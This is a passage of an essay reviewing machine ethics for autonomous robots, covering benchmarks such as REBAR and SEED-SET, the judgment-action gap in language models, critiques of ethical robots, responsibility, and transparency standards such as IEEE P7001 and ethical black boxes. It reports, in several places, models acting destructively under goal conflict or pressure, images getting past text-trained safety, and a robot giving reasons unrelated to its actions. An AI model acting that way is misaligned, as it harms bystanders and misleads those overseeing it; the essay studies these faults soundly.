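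The programs in MoralityGym learned to follow norms, but people had to choose the norms, rank them and set the penalty. Experience of the task alone taught the programs nothing about ethics. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to carry out a moral code, but it provides no evidence that a machine can learn which code to follow.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated military quadcopter that searches an area and reports targets such as mobile radar systems. The paper broke five broad principles for military AI down into 135 measurable checks.

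Each check has an "ethical difficulty", but in the example of detecting a vehicle, this depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which affect how hard the vehicle is to see rather than how hard a moral choice is. The scoring can also make a failure look like progress to anyone who reads only the score. A drone's score on a group of checks is the difficulty of the easiest one it passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passes. In a worked example, a drone passes two checks, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and scores 30 with 100% confidence. In the next run it fails the easier check, so its score rises to 80 and its confidence falls to 50%.

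Across 215 simulated set-ups, the drone was good at telling civilians from enemy forces and usually completed its mission. But confidence that it would not mark targets near civilians was low, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

The drone could recognise bystanders and still engage a target next to them. The conditions described for engaging a target include a confident detection, views from several angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. These make identifying the target more reliable, but they don't take into account who is standing next to it. Better recognition of civilians wouldn't fix this unless the software also used that information when deciding whether to mark a target.

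*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier problem, how to find the situations worth testing. One of its examples is a firefighting drone that must decide whether to spray retardant, which can cause chemical damage, or keep searching while a fire may be spreading. The method simulates a situation and measures the damage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares pairs of results on behalf of the people affected, and a statistical model uses these comparisons to pick the next situations to simulate.

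The team also applied the method to electricity networks and traffic routes, and reports that it produced up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods, which could save a lot of expensive testing. But GPT-4o applied moral priorities that the researchers had already chosen, much as the programs in MoralityGym applied priorities chosen by people. For the electricity network, the researchers told it to put underserved areas first and cost second.

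SEED-SET also evaluates a system by its results. A drone could do well in these tests without any moral reasoning if its ordinary software happened to cause little damage.

### Whether ethical reasoning is still absent

Whether robots still lack ethical reasoning at the end of 2026 depends on whether the term means an ethical module, ethical thought by their makers, or acceptable behaviour.

The claim about modules is much weaker than it was in 2018. Developers can now get a reasoning model that can refuse an unsafe step, or give a model a constitution to check instructions against. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to respect other people's privacy and property. A robot that checked its plans against that rule would be reasoning ethically in a modest sense, whereas stopping when a person comes near is only a safeguard. However, these are mostly research systems or products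 for developers, and they don't show what is inside the vacuum cleaners and delivery robots already in use.

Foundation models also make a new kind of absence possible, in which a robot has relevant ethical knowledge but doesn't use it. A delivery robot might run a model that could easily explain why it should avoid a school gate at home time. If the robot's software only ever queries the model for the quickest route, that knowledge never affects its route. In 2018, engineers would have had to program the knowledge themselves. Now they may only need to prompt the model for it, which is far less work, though they still have to make sure the answer changes the route.

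Google DeepMind has published several benchmarks and restricts how customers may use its model, so the charge that makers give ethics no thought clearly doesn't apply to it. However, its published work focuses heavily on preventing injuries, and one company can't represent the whole industry.

The claim that autonomous robots' decisions lack ethical reasoning holds up best for behaviour, at least among robots controlled by foundation models. These robots' answers to written ethical questions are now quite good, but they still do harmful things that their models could probably have identified as harmful if asked.

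### Good answers without stable reasons

A deeper objection to the bottom-up approach is that a model may give the right answer to a moral question without any stable reason for it, so a small, irrelevant change could produce a different answer.

There is good evidence of this instability. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' judgements on moral dilemmas presented as text, captions and images. The format affected the judgements, and images could get past safety training that works on text. This is especially bad for robots, which get most of their information about a scene from cameras.

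*MM-SCALE* (2026) examined whether models base their verdicts on the right evidence. It paired 8,444 images with nearly 22,000 possible actions, and people recorded whether their judgement of each action depended on the text, the image or both. The models often described what was in the image but didn't use it to reach their verdicts. Such a model could mention a toddler beside a stove and then approve the plan for the same reasons it would give if the kitchen were empty.

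A model can also act against its own moral judgment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) calls this the judgment-action gap. To measure it, the researchers asked a model to judge what was right in a scenario as an outside observer, then placed it in the same scenario and had it act. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that this sort of gap "widens sharply" when models work as autonomous agents. Models that scored well on moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or someone put pressure on them. Those were software agents, but a robot running on such a model could have the same fault.

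Supporters can reply that people are inconsistent too. Psychologists have studied the gap between moral judgement and moral action in humans for decades, and few people conclude from it that humans have no ethical reasoning. Models also do not always act against their judgement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models' own decisions followed what they judged to be right, even when they predicted that people would do something else. Their judgements did change with the situation, but some changes are reasonable, since most people think that a friend and a stranger can have different claims on them.

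This is a good reply to anyone who says that models have no ethical reasoning at all, but a weaker defence of letting them control robots. One person's bad judgement affects the people they deal with, while a fault in a popular model could appear in thousands of homes at once.

Engineers could test whether a robot acts for stable reasons without settling what goes on inside its model. They could give it the same cooking task in kitchens with different wallpaper and word the request in several ways, none of which should affect how safely it behaves. Then they could put a toddler next to the stove, which should make it act more cautiously. If the robot changed its behaviour for the toddler but not for the wallpaper or the wording, across many homes and tasks, the objection would lose most of its practical force.

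## The view that ethics should stay with people

Critics who think moral decisions belong to people might object even to a robot that passed that kitchen test. Some say careful design makes ethical reasoning unnecessary in robots. Others doubt that any machine can reason ethically, or fear that makers will avoid responsibility for a robot's actions by calling it ethical. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the others, so each needs its own reply.

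### Whether safe design is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, made the best-known case that ethical robots are unnecessary. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral matters beyond safety, without human input at the time. This is roughly what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. They rejected all seven of the reasons they examined that researchers give for building one.

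One reason given for building robots that can reason about ethics is that such robots are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in places such as hospitals, where lives are at stake, but they deny that working there gives a machine a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do.

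*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers, who often disagree. One of them, Fabio Fossa, objects that Corti is a poor example because it isn't autonomous. If someone automated the whole emergency line, the software would take over the operator's moral role as well. In his view, whoever automates a task that requires a person's moral judgement must either build in some substitute for that judgement or do without it.

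Supporters of ethical reasoning in robots also say that it would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people already know how to make dangerous machines safe. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe. But they describe three kinds of situation where safety isn't enough:

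- The robot could allow harm by doing nothing. A merely safe robot won't knock anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse doesn't have enough medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

Fixed rules could deal with much of this. A lifeguard robot would rescue swimmers because that is its job, and a hospital can set its triage priorities in advance. If a patient refuses medication, a designer could have the robot remind them twice and then tell a nurse, with stricter rules for drugs that are unsafe to miss. But a man who has just heard that his wife has died might ask the robot to leave him alone for an hour. A good carer would weigh the risk of a late dose against the cruelty of pestering him. A designer is unlikely to have written a rule for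 this situation, though a robot could do better than its rules only if it understood what had happened.

Even one of the researchers who replied to the critique, Alejandro Rosas, thinks that the care robots of the time could manage without moral reasoning. In his account, a patient's needs are facts, and the robot can follow rules that link each set of facts to an action. Only the programmers need to know the moral principles behind those rules. He expects this approach to fail if the robot must make a patient feel cared for as a friend would.

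Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that robots should try to prevent their own misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. However, the breathalyser lock that traps her is a fixed safety feature, the kind of design they recommend. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car able to consider the ethical question would be better than one that simply refuses to start. That is true only if the car can find out about the violence, which a breathalyser can't detect. A button to call an emergency operator would probably help her more than either car.

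The critique is stronger on public trust. Supporters claim that moral competence would make people trust robots, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what people are supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, its makers should open it to inspection; if it is the designers, they need a code of conduct; and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates. None of these requires a robot that reasons about ethics. The two also find it inconsistent to say that robots need morals because they are unpredictable, and then to expect people to trust those robots.

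Formosa and Ryan separate two kinds of trust. People trust a car to start because it usually does, and they trust a friend because they understand why she acts as she does. Ethical reasoning might make a robot's reasons easier to understand but its behavior harder to predict, increasing the second kind of trust and reducing the first. An ordinary bomb is more predictable than a weapon that might hold back because a child is nearby. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust doesn't count for or against ethical robots in general, which makes it a weak reason to build them unless studies show that people trust them more.

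Another claim is that machines would reason about morality better than people, because they don't get tired or take sides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" assumes a known moral truth to judge the reasoning by. They add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer the first point with the example of a driver who has a fraction of a second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child. The driver can only act on instinct, while a car's computer may have time to compare the two options. They take the loss of skill more seriously, but see it as a reason to limit how many moral decisions people hand over.

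Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots whose makers claim they have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called this premature because nobody had started developing such robots commercially. Google DeepMind has since released its reasoning model for robots, but it describes the model's refusals as safety. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted makers to use the word "safety", so their moratorium might not apply to the model.

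### Whether a machine can be moral

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, traces morality to the body in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017). She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who argues that morality grew out of the brain chemistry that bonds mammals to their families. Mammals look after themselves, extend that care to their kin and suffer when others exclude them. Capuchin monkeys working for treats have refused to cooperate after seeing another monkey get a better treat for the same work. A robot feels nothing if someone removes one of its wheels, so Sharkey sees no basis for it to care about injuries to anyone else.

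Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, thinks the emphasis on biology is misleading. He reads Sharkey as claiming that moral agency depends on emotions such as sympathy, shame and resentment, and then assuming that only living things can have them. Philosophers disagree about which emotions matter. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, cites Jesse Prinz, who argues that people can make moral judgements without empathy but not without emotions such as anger.

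The Andersons, who also contributed to the replies Poulsen and colleagues collected, question whether a moral agent needs feelings, since feelings often lead people to behave badly. They think a robot must recognise people's feelings and respond properly to them, but needn't have any itself.

Sharkey is probably right that current robots aren't full ethical agents, but hardly anyone in this debate claims they are. Ethical reasoning requires much less than full agency. Software can compare the danger two routes pose to children without caring about children, just as a chess program can compare moves without wanting to win.

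She advises keeping robots out of roles that require moral decisions. A robot teacher would have to decide when to punish a child, and a robot carer when to pass on private information. Her main reason is that she expected robots to misread social situations for the foreseeable future. Foundation models have improved a lot since then, so the advice needs regular review. She also cites an argument that doesn't depend on how capable robots are. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, held that people have a right to have other people make life-and-death decisions about them.

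Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that made no moral mistakes would not act for the right reasons, because it can't treat anything as a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Most people would object to an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

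The first objection is weaker against machines that learn. Formosa and Ryan point out that people also struggled to write down how to play Go like an expert, yet programs learned to play that well. How much the second objection matters depends on what the machine is doing. Many people care whether anyone appreciated the value of a life taken by a weapon, but a wheelchair user who wants a clear ramp has no reason to care about a delivery robot's motives for parking elsewhere. Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

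Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, agrees that an agent must act for reasons, but argues that a machine could do so. He also argues that a machine that really did so would have to be ethical. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Behaviour is an action only if it has two explanations, a physical one and one based on reasons that the agent could give. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation.
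2. A reason that justifies an action for one agent justifies it for every agent with the same reason. Someone who lies because it is convenient is therefore choosing a policy of convenient lying for everyone.
3. If everyone followed that policy, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being convenient. The liar's reasons therefore contradict each other.
4. Contradictory reasons can't explain behaviour, so an unethical act isn't really an action.
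5. An autonomous machine is one that acts, in this strict sense, so it must be ethical.

Hooker imagines a household robot that hasn't done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusting and that a mechanic told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if she can regularly have conversations like this with it, even if she knows exactly how its program works.

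Ruffo warned in 2012 that a machine with a Kantian code might refuse to lie even to protect a refugee. Hooker replies that this lie passes his test because it would still achieve its purpose, keeping the refugee's location from the authorities, if everyone in that position lied. The authorities would probably stop believing them, but they still wouldn't know where the refugee was.

Hooker's theory covers some wrongs that injure nobody. One of his principles forbids a plan that the agent has to believe would conflict with somebody else's ethical plan. For example, a robot that knew a wheelchair user was heading for a ramp would not be allowed to park across it.

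But Hooker's main conclusion is true largely by definition. Most people would say that a burglar acts for a reason, but Hooker has to call the burglary mere behaviour. His definition of "autonomous" is also much narrower than an engineer's. A delivery robot that plans its own route may not be autonomous in his sense, so its ability to work alone doesn't make it ethical. Conversation is also an unreliable test, because a robot could give its owner a sensible reason that had nothing to do with what it did. The experiment with G0.5 showed that a robot model's words needn't match its movements.

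Even a robot that acts for reasons might be unable to answer for its actions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to respond appropriately when people blame it, because it will sometimes make mistakes. Engineers could probably build a simple version of this, such as a delivery robot that treats an angry shout as a signal to slow down. That would help the next pedestrian, but the robot would have no money to give someone who needs treatment for a wrist it has already broken.

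### Blame and misuse

Some critics think it is dangerous to call a machine moral at all. The philosopher Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller compare a person who opens a door for someone carrying a package with an automatic door that does the same. As Sharkey recounts, they think that only the person deserves praise, because the automatic door's behaviour depends on its designers. Johnson argues similarly that even if a landmine could assess its surroundings and decide whether to explode, the people who designed and planted it would remain responsible.

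The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further and, according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, wants designers to make sure that robots are not moral agents, so that they remain tools and their owners remain responsible for them. If a household robot were autonomous in the sense of Hooker's theory, its owner couldn't ethically throw it away to make room for a newer one, which is the kind of situation Bryson wants to avoid.

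The fear that makers will use ethical robots to avoid blame is reasonable, but makers can avoid blame without them. After the Volvo demonstration in 2015, the company pointed to a feature the buyers hadn't paid for. Building robots that reason about ethics also doesn't have to excuse their makers. The Andersons want to build such robots, and say that the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on the people who designed and built it.

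In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated a different danger. They built a robot that helped a second robot, standing in for a person, make the right choice in a simple game. It chose its actions much as Winfield's earlier robots with a consequence engine did. A small change made the same robot compete with the "person" or work against it. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot needs to understand what people want and how they will behave, and that someone could use the same abilities to exploit people.

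Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured ethical robots at that point, provided that laws prevented misuse. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he had become much more doubtful, especially about driverless cars. He worried about dishonest manufacturers, users who change a robot's ethical settings and, most of all, hackers. He suggested strong encryption and settings that users can't change, but didn't expect these to stop the most determined attackers.

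The risk of hacking is a good reason to secure robots, but a weaker reason to leave out ethical reasoning. A driverless car without explicit ethics still has to predict where pedestrians will walk so that it can avoid them, and Winfield accepts that hackers could misuse such a car too. He thinks ethical robots are more vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. If he is right, the risk is greatest in robots with the short written codes that supporters of the top-down approach prefer. However, an inspector can also detect tampering more easily in a short code.

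### Whether a robot that learns is responsible

Vanderelst and Winfield hold that people must always be responsible for how robots behave. Alaieri and Vellino think a robot that learns could take on some of that responsibility. They use three senses of responsibility from the philosopher Marek Jarvik. Causal responsibility means having made something happen. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. Liability responsibility means being the one to praise or blame for the result.

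The Tempe crash shows that causal responsibility and role responsibility can be separate. The car's software had causal responsibility because it helped to cause Elaine Herzberg's death. The safety operator had role responsibility because her job was to watch the road. Deciding who was liable meant asking what the operator and Uber could and should have done differently, and blaming the car as well would not have helped to answer that.

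Alaieri and Vellino also attribute role responsibility to machines, such as software that blocks a customer's bank card when it detects unusual purchases. This uses the term loosely. A smoke alarm has a role too, but if it has no battery, the landlord is the one who has neglected a duty.

Alaieri and Vellino hold designers responsible for the rules they write for a robot, along with any owner who knows about those rules. If the robot develops its rules from experience, they place the burden for mistakes "more evidently on the machine's shoulders". They compare such robots to children who eventually learn to make their own decisions.

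The conclusion doesn't follow, and their own example of Tay is evidence against it. Tay learned from its users, so by this argument it should carry much of the responsibility for its remarks. But they also call it blameless, because it never intended to offend anyone. If blame requires intention, the ability to learn isn't enough to make a machine blameworthy.

People also decide much of how a robot learns. Suppose a company rewards its delivery robots only for speed, and they learn to brush past pedestrians. No engineer wrote that rule, but people chose the reward and released the robots. Sharkey cites Patrick Hew's argument that machine learning still depends on rules supplied by people. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) goes further and argues that even a robot with every capacity needed for moral agency would have a history that undermined its responsibility. Anyone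 who accepts this argument has to explain why a human upbringing doesn't also undermine responsibility, since children don't choose their parents or schools. One difference is that a company, unlike a parent, can choose what its robots are rewarded for and test the results before releasing them.

Learning can make a robot's behaviour harder to foresee, which may reduce the blame its designer deserves, but it doesn't follow that the robot deserves the rest. If a healthy-looking branch falls on a parked car, the gardener may be blameless, but we don't blame the tree instead. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody seems fully responsible for what a machine did.

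Accepting the claim in law would also create a bad incentive, because a company could reduce its liability by letting its robots learn instead of writing rules for them. Alaieri and Vellino similarly warn that excusing makers and users could encourage people to build harmful robots.

Learning can still change which people are responsible. Tay's abusive users deserve some of the blame for its remarks, and an owner who trains a robot badly may deserve some for what it does next. Formosa and Ryan compare this to owning a dog, where an owner can be responsible for a bite without fully controlling the dog. They also mention a proposal to make everyone who uses driverless cars pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks to others. This would pay for injuries, though some victims would still want a particular person punished.

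Hooker calls responsibility a "nonproblem" and prefers to ask which incentives produce good behaviour. Under strict liability in American product law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect however careful it was, and the cost becomes part of the product's price. This is a sensible way to compensate people, but questions of responsibility remain, because lawmakers can't choose good incentives without knowing who could have prevented the harm. After the Tempe crash, higher damages would have had no effect on the car, but they might have persuaded Uber to supervise its operators better.

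### What designers can foresee

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Adam Poulsen, first author of the collected replies, wants robots to make ethical decisions only in situations that designers chose beforehand, and never at the expense of safety. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls because independence matters to her, but takes them back if she is about to hit someone. The Andersons would keep people involved wherever the ethics is in dispute. Critics such as van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not object to robots working in hospitals.

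They disagree about whether designers can foresee what a robot will encounter. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that nobody can predict everything a complex machine will do, but they argue that people can restrict where it operates. AlphaGo's developers couldn't predict its next move, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. Robbins later developed the idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid robot at a sink might. The equivalent for driverless cars would be zones with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and with signs that the cars can read in any weather.

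Formosa and Ryan reply that this could make people less safe overall, because everyone outside the zones would still depend on human drivers. Waymo's low crash rate on ordinary streets supports this argument. They add that a zone can't prevent every surprise, since a car may break down in front of another or an animal may get through the fence. Ben Byford, another of the eight, warns that a robot with only fixed safety features may do nothing in a situation that nobody coded for.

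Designers don't have to foresee every situation if the robot has a fallback response that is acceptable in the ones they missed. Stopping is often acceptable for a delivery robot, but not for a car on a freeway. Waymo had millions of miles of driving experience, yet one of its cars still tried to pass a police traffic break.

But surprises also weaken the case for ethical robots, because designers can't test how a robot's ethical reasoning will handle a situation they didn't foresee. Sharkey's doubts apply most strongly here, since a robot is most likely to misunderstand people's actions when the social situation is unfamiliar. Ethical reasoning is worth adding only if it handles surprises better than a simple fixed response would.

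Whether ethics should stay with people is partly a factual question, and the answer may differ between robots. A company with delivery robots on a university campus could record every time a robot calls a person for help, and why. If all the calls in a year concern the same few blocked paths, its engineers can write rules for them. If new kinds of problem turn up every week, the company will have to restrict the robots further, pay people to keep answering the calls, or find a way for the robots to weigh such problems themselves.

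## The argument that an ethical robot must be transparent, predictable and explainable

If a delivery company lets its robots weigh moral problems themselves, everyone on the pavement has to rely on the results. Alaieri and Vellino argue that people can reasonably do so only if they know which ethical principles a robot applies, can predict how it will apply them, and can get an explanation afterwards. Their 2016 paper spreads the argument over several pages. Put in order, it runs like this:

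1. Robots will take on more tasks that affect people's safety, health and lives, so people will have to rely on robots' ethical decisions.
2. People need grounds for this reliance, because a robot that fails to follow ethical principles could hurt them.
3. Repeated good experience of a robot's decisions is one ground.
4. Knowing which principles the robot applies is another.
5. So is knowing that it applies them predictably.
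6. So is an explanation after the decision, which lets a person check whether the decision was sound.
7. A robot that learns can change how it generates and compares its options, so its decisions may become hard to predict and to explain.
8. Therefore an ethical robot should be transparent, predictable and explainable, and a robot that learns is harder to trust.

Alaieri and Vellino are inconsistent about whether people need all of these grounds for trust. They write that good experience and predictable, explainable decisions will "contribute" to trust, but also that a person without a coherent explanation has no grounds for trust at all. The second claim can't be right if good experience is a ground. Most people don't know how a lift decides which floor to visit next, but they trust it because lifts nearly always arrive safely.

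Good experience with a robot is much weaker evidence about its ethics than about its routine performance, because ethically hard cases are rare. Suppose a delivery robot does something seriously wrong on one trip in 10,000. A customer who has ordered 100 pizzas has a 99% chance of never having seen this happen on one of her deliveries. Her experience is a good reason to expect hot pizza, but it is very little evidence of what the robot does when a child falls over in front of it. Somebody has to know the robot's rules or test it in that situation to find out.

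### Right answers that nobody can follow

Alaieri and Vellino argue for explanations using their trolley-problem robot, whose choice is right but looks wrong to an onlooker. They expect that an explanation she understood could win her trust. They write that such explanations could even be "quite impressive" and eventually convince people that robots make better ethical decisions than humans.

An onlooker can be impressed by a robot's explanation without having checked it. Suppose the robot tells her that it sacrificed one person because each of its eleven other options would have killed more. A robot with a faulty simulator could tell her the same thing. The explanation is still useful because an engineer with the robot's records could test it, but the onlooker's trust is justified only as far as that test supports the explanation.

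Alaieri and Vellino's other example is the Go program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. (Their description roughly reverses these two roles.) They think engineers could train an ethical reasoner in a similar way, on pairs of situations and good responses. But they also see AlphaGo as a warning, because its developers struggled to explain some of its moves against Lee Se-dol.

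AlphaGo's best-known move against Lee Sedol was move 37 of the second game, which some commentators first took for a mistake. The developers found that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. They could therefore partly trace how AlphaGo had chosen the move. Its search had found a good move that human players would almost never try, but the developers couldn't get from the numbers the sort of reason a Go teacher would give a pupil.

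Anyone could trust AlphaGo to play well without understanding its moves, because Go has a final score and AlphaGo won four games out of five. When a care robot overrides a patient's refusal of medicine, there is no score that everybody accepts, so people have to judge the decision by its reasons. This makes AlphaGo a better example for the argument than Alaieri and Vellino seem to realise.

Requiring explanations could make a system perform worse. A version of AlphaGo restricted to moves its developers could explain would probably have lost more games. It is not clear that the same requirement would make ethical robots perform worse. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) restates the case for transparency and cites work by Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, who argue that interpretable models may be about as accurate as opaque ones.

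### Disclosure, operation and explanation

In his 2018 thesis, Alaieri developed the argument into a model of makers' obligations to people at three stages. Before anyone uses the robot, the maker discloses the robot's ethical principles, the social values and regional laws it follows, and how autonomous it is.

While it is running, the robot shows its task, the information it is using and what it has detected around it. A driverless car might show its passengers that it is slowing down for pedestrians, along with the vehicles, cyclists and road signs it has detected. Alaieri adapted this stage from Joseph Lyons but left out the robot's intent, which Lyons also wanted robots to communicate. This omission is odd, because a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot mostly wants to know where it is about to go.

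After something goes wrong, the maker explains what caused the problem and how the robot reached its decision. The cause could be a technical fault, a missing principle or a mistake in the ethical reasoning. The explanation needs enough detail to answer people's questions, but not so much that only experts can use it.

For the first stage, Alaieri proposes a product label like the sticker that manufacturers must put on new cars sold in the United States. He describes what each of the label's five parts should disclose, and the table applies them to an imaginary pizza-delivery robot.

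| Part of the label | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Societal values and ethical principles | Never crosses on a red signal or parks on a ramp. Among the remaining routes, picks the one least likely to injure anyone, then the quickest. Follows local pavement laws. Suitable for customers aged 12 and over. |
| Machine learning and input data | Learns journey times from past trips. Does not change its ethical rules through learning. |
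| System editing | The shop can change the delivery area and lower the top speed. Nobody outside the manufacturer can change the ethical rules. |
| Autonomy level and role | Plans its route and crosses quiet roads alone. Calls a human operator if something blocks its path for two minutes. |
| User privacy and communication | Films its surroundings and deletes the video after a day unless there is an incident. Shares its position with the shop and the locations of obstacles with other robots. |

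A shop owner could learn a lot from this label, such as that the robot won't get worse at ethics by picking up bad habits. But she still wouldn't know how it estimates the chance of injury, or whether it counts making an old man step into the road as a risk to him. The old man would probably never see the label, because it goes to the robot's buyer.

A label can also be false. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Alaieri mentions the scandal as an example of damage to a company's reputation, but it is also a reason to have someone other than the maker check the label.

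### Grading transparency for different people

A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) deals with the old man's problem by treating bystanders as a separate group. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. An earlier survey had found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but the guidelines defined it vaguely and in different ways. The working group wanted something an assessor could test.

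The standard grades a system separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At each level, the assessor only has to decide whether a particular feature is present. This simplified version of the draft covers robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
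| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

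On the scale for users, level 3 corresponds to explainability and level 4 to predictability. The scale for the public first requires that people can tell the machine is a machine, then adds information about the data it collects. Certifiers get evidence of how the maker tested the robot and, at higher levels, material such as a simulation of it. Lawyers get the company's risk assessments and records of how it manages quality and ethics.

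Winfield and colleagues work through the example of a fictional company designing a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company aims for level 2 for users and decides against a "why" function, because the robot does only a few things and can signal them with lights and sounds. It aims for level 3 for investigators, because the robot doesn't learn. Leaving out the "why" function is sensible, since it would make the robot more expensive without helping anyone.

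IEEE (2022) published the final standard in March of that year. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels as running from minimally acceptable to stringent. Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and say its maker should state the level for each group.

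The grades also measure only what people can find out about a robot, so a robot with appalling principles could score well. A delivery robot could meet level 4 for investigators even if its log listed "pedestrians' delay: ignored" among the reasons for every decision.

### What an ethical black box stores

The log in the investigators' column is what Winfield and Marina Jirotka had earlier called an ethical black box, after the flight recorders in aircraft. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, drafted a standard for it, with three kinds of record:

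- A record about the robot, including its name, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- A record about the log, including how many entries it holds and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- Many records of what the robot did. These can include the movements its software ordered and the movements it made, its battery level, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, typed commands, and a code for each decision with the reason for it.

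When the memory is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. This conflicts slightly with explainability, because a robot that used the log to answer "why did you just do that?" would break the one-way rule, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge.

The word "ethical" in the name expresses their view that using social robots without a recorder would be irresponsible, but the box doesn't have to store anything about ethics. In the third kind of record, the decision and its reason are optional, as is everything else except bookkeeping details such as the time. Charisi and colleagues had wanted more recorded, most importantly the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the module that vetoes unethical actions. Without it, an investigator could learn that a robot had turned left but not whether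 it had considered the people on that side.

In February 2024, a team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested a recorder by staging an accident. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, in which volunteers played warehouse workers. One of them, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton, a robotic frame that helps its wearer lift things. It follows its wearer's muscles, so it isn't an autonomous robot. Paul scuffled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Later, a box fell on Paul while he was working alone. Two other volunteers, who hadn't seen either incident, then investigated using interviews and the recorder, which stored 12 measurements a second.

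The box was easy to explain. All the measurements had dropped to zero at that moment, so the exoskeleton had lost power (the organisers had disconnected it on purpose). The scuffle was harder to explain. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but the investigators couldn't be confident because a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. They could therefore use the recorder to answer the mechanical question, but not the moral question of whether one man had pushed another.

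The staged accident shows that a log is useful only if it includes the relevant data, though a single case can't show how often recorders would help. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a successor to these recorders for incidents involving several machines and companies. It would identify causes as well as log events, so that safety investigators and insurers could work from the same record.

### Predictable in what matters

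Alaieri and Vellino want a robot to apply its principles in a way that is "deterministic and predictable", but a deterministic robot can still be unpredictable. Even if the same input always gives the same output, people can predict the output only if they know the input and can work through the calculation. The Bristol robot that tried to keep two stand-ins for people out of a hole followed one fixed rule, but tiny differences in where and when the robot and the stand-ins started could change which of them it saved.

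A robot that learns can be as deterministic as one that follows written rules. Once engineers stop training a neural network, they can normally run it so that the same input always gives the same output. A robot is hard to predict when it keeps learning after delivery, or when its calculations are too complicated for anyone to anticipate.

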